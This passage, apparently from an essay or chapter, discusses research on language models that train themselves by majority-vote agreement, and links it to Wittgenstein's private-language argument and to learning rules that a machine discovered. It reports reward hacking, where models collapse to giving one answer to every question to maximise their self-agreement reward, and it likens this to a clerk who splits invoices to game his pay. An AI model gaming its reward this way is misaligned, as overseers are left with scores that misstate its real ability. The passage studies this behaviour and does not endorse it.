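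Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that gave 32 answers to each problem. At its best, the trained model scored about twice as high as the original on three competitions it had not trained on. On two of the three training sets, it roughly matched a model trained on the correct answers.

On the third and hardest set, of about 17,400 problems, the model's accuracy rose for 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while its reward for agreeing with itself rose sharply. Shafayat and colleagues found that it was writing almost random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Always giving the same answer maximizes the reward under the majority rule, because the model's answers then always agree.

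Later work suggests that this also happens with other models and rules. He and colleagues compared five ways of rewarding a model for confidence or agreement, and found that nearly all settings eventually made it worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates. One rule led to very short answers, and two led to repetitive ones. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting remained stable over long training for only one of the models tested, which specialised in mathematics.

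### When wrong votes cancel out

The example of the bolts shows what would happen if a model trained on one problem. In practice, a model trains on hundreds at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this makes wrong votes much less harmful. In their experiments, a problem's own vote accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem, and the other problems in the batch accounted for the rest.

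Forgetting loose bolts has little in common with misplacing a minus sign, so training on these two mistakes pushes the model in unrelated directions. Working carefully helps with both problems, so training that encourages it pushes the model in a shared direction. 100 equal pushes add up to 100 units if they go the same way, but only about 10 if their directions are unrelated. In the first batch that Wilson and colleagues studied, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. They estimated that the update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of these.

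They also gave a model deliberately wrong marks. When they reversed about 20% of the marks at random, the average direction of training stayed the same. When they reversed the same proportion by a rule that favoured short wrong answers over long right ones, training went in a very different direction. At about 30%, it went slightly the wrong way. Whether the grader keeps making the same kind of mistake therefore matters more than how often it is wrong.

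Even so, true answers gave better results after 20 updates. The majority of 64 answers was right on 84.5% of 500 test problems with true answers and on 77.2% with voting, up from 74.7% at the start.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why training on many problems can nevertheless end in collapse. He and colleagues had found that training was stable with up to 128 problems, but that with 512 or more the model learned to exploit its reward. Ding considers problems with two possible answers, on which a model votes three times. If p is the probability of one of the answers, the average push towards it is proportional to

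p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is zero at p = 0.5 and positive above it, so any slight preference grows. The value is largest at about p = 0.79 and shrinks as the model becomes certain.

Now suppose the model also has a slight general preference for the number 12. Each problem has its own reasons for an answer, and the more problems there are, the smaller each one's share of the training. But every problem trains the general preference. If the model becomes certain of its separate answers first, the preference does little harm. If there are enough problems, the preference wins, and the model answers 12 to everything. Ding puts the critical number of problems at about

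ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial shared preference, λ is how strongly it affects each answer, and G is smaller for models that start out more confident. Doubling λ therefore reduces the critical number to about a quarter. In a small language-model-like network, Ding prevented the collapse by removing the part that could shift all the answers together, and caused it again by putting that part back.

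These results are more compatible than they seem. Wilson and colleagues found that unrelated errors cancel out over a short run, whereas Ding's collapse comes from an error that all the problems share. If a grader makes the same error on every problem, more grading by it won't reveal the error.

### What an outside check adds

Wittgenstein's diarist had no way to be wrong about "S". A model that grades itself by majority vote can at first be wrong by its own test, since four of its ten answers about the bolts disagree with the majority. The majority answer always passes, however, and as training goes on, the model's answers converge on it until all its answers match the majority and none can fail.

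The experiments don't prove Wittgenstein's argument, because he thought the diarist had no standard at all, while the model's answer of 12 is false by the standards of arithmetic. We can call this a collapse only because we know how many bolts there are. The early gains also show that agreement can be good evidence of truth for a while, as long as something else has already made the right answers more common.

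The model lacks both a standard that it can fail to match and assurance that the standard is right. One of the remedies that Shafayat and colleagues tried supplied only the first. They had the original model vote once on every problem, then trained on those fixed answers. This was much more stable because the standard no longer moved with the model. But if the original model voted for 12, a model that later worked out the correct total would get no reward.

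Another remedy was to compare the model with true answers to only 1% of the problems and stop training when it began to do worse on them. This added a standard by which all ten answers could be wrong. Running a program provides such a standard in *Absolute Zero*. He and colleagues point out that such a check doesn't get weaker as the model changes, and report early evidence that models can keep improving with outside checks like these.

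A computer can run code to check a model's prediction and reveal an error, without taking part in any custom or holding anyone to a standard. The check therefore needn't come from a person or a community. This supports Blackburn's reply to Wittgenstein that a diarist could be wrong if he used his entries to make predictions. But it was Zhao and colleagues who decided that a mismatch with the computer's output should count against the model.

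### A learning rule that a machine found

Researchers usually also write the rule for how a learner changes after a reward. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues had a machine search for this rule. An earlier project, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for both what a learner should predict and how it should learn from its predictions.

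In the new work, a population of agents played many different games. A second network, the meta-network, determined how the agents changed in response to what happened. The search then adjusted the meta-network using the whole population's experience, and repeated the process. Lehman (2025) notes in *AI that develops its own algorithms* that the resulting rule improved as the number of different training environments increased.

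The best-known version, Disco57, scored 13.86 on a standard set of Atari games, where 1 is a human player's level, according to a reader's *Paper Notes* (2026). It beat the rules people had designed and also worked on games not used in the search. Oh and colleagues found that agents using the rule had learned to predict things nobody had specified, such as when a large reward was coming and how varied their own future choices would be.

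The search selected the learning rule, a choice researchers had made themselves for decades. The researchers still chose the games, and the game scores determined which learning rules survived. If they had reversed the scores, the same search would have favored rules that led to losing.

### Criteria chosen by earlier criteria

The game scores selected a learning rule, and the rule then determined which moves the agents learned to make. Someone could use this pattern to argue that no machine can ever set its own criteria:

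1. A machine that adopts a new criterion must pick it either by chance or by an earlier criterion.
2. The same is true of the earlier criterion, unless somebody wrote it.
3. The machine hasn't existed forever, so this series must end in chance or in something that somebody wrote.
4. Chance doesn't make a criterion the machine's own, and neither does somebody else's writing it.
5. So none of the machine's criteria are its own.

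If the argument worked, it would also show that people can't have criteria of their own. Its last step is mistaken, because a criterion's origin doesn't determine whose it is. A later criterion in the series might be the machine's own even if the first one wasn't.

A criterion can also conflict with the earlier one used to select it. Suppose engineers test 50 cleaning robots with different rewards and keep the design that most reliably finds its dock in a new building. The winner is a robot rewarded for learning progress, because it explores each building thoroughly. In a building full of interesting things, it might go on exploring until its battery is flat, failing the engineers' test while still earning a high reward. The engineers chose this reward because of their test, but the test does not determine which behavior earns it.

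The argument identifies a limit of the systems researchers have built so far. *Absolute Zero* lets a model choose its problems, but the model can't decide that problems it can barely solve are a bad guide to what is worth learning. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still set the priorities for its automated research.

People can adopt one criterion in order to meet another, then use the first to judge the second. A student might learn to check proofs only to pass an exam. If she then finds a mistake in the official solution, she may refuse to copy it, even if she loses marks.

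### Exploiting a reward or adopting another standard

A machine can disappoint its designers without doing what this student did. Suppose a company pays its clerks for each invoice they process. One clerk splits every invoice in two and doubles his pay. Another refuses to process an invoice for goods that never arrived, and loses the pay for it. The company planned for neither, but only the second clerk is following a standard other than the pay rule. The first is doing what that rule rewards, and would stop if the company paid by the hour.

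A model that gives the same answer to every question resembles the clerk who splits invoices. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that after a model collapsed in this way, its reasoning stayed mostly orderly, but it put the same wrong answer in the box for final answers. Its results on coding and general knowledge tests hardly changed. This looks more like a trick for scoring well on one kind of problem than a new standard of correctness.

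Changing the reward to see whether the behaviour continues is an imperfect test of this, because a model that has collapsed to a single answer could pass for the wrong reason. A common training method compares the reward for each answer with the average for the same problem. If engineers start giving a reward of 1 for 15 and 0 for anything else, and all ten of the model's answers are 12, every reward equals the average of 0. The model then has no difference to learn from and goes on answering 12. If one of the ten answers were 15, the average would be 0.1. That answer's reward would be 0.9 above the average and the others 0.1 below, so training would begin to move the model towards 15.

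The model's persistence would therefore be no evidence about its standards. The clerk who refuses the false invoice knows that she could process it and be paid. To show standards in the same way, a model would have to come up with the answer that earns the reward, find what is wrong with it, and give a different answer anyway. Majority voting discourages this. If nine answers are 12 and the tenth is 15 because it includes the loose bolts, training makes the tenth answer less likely.
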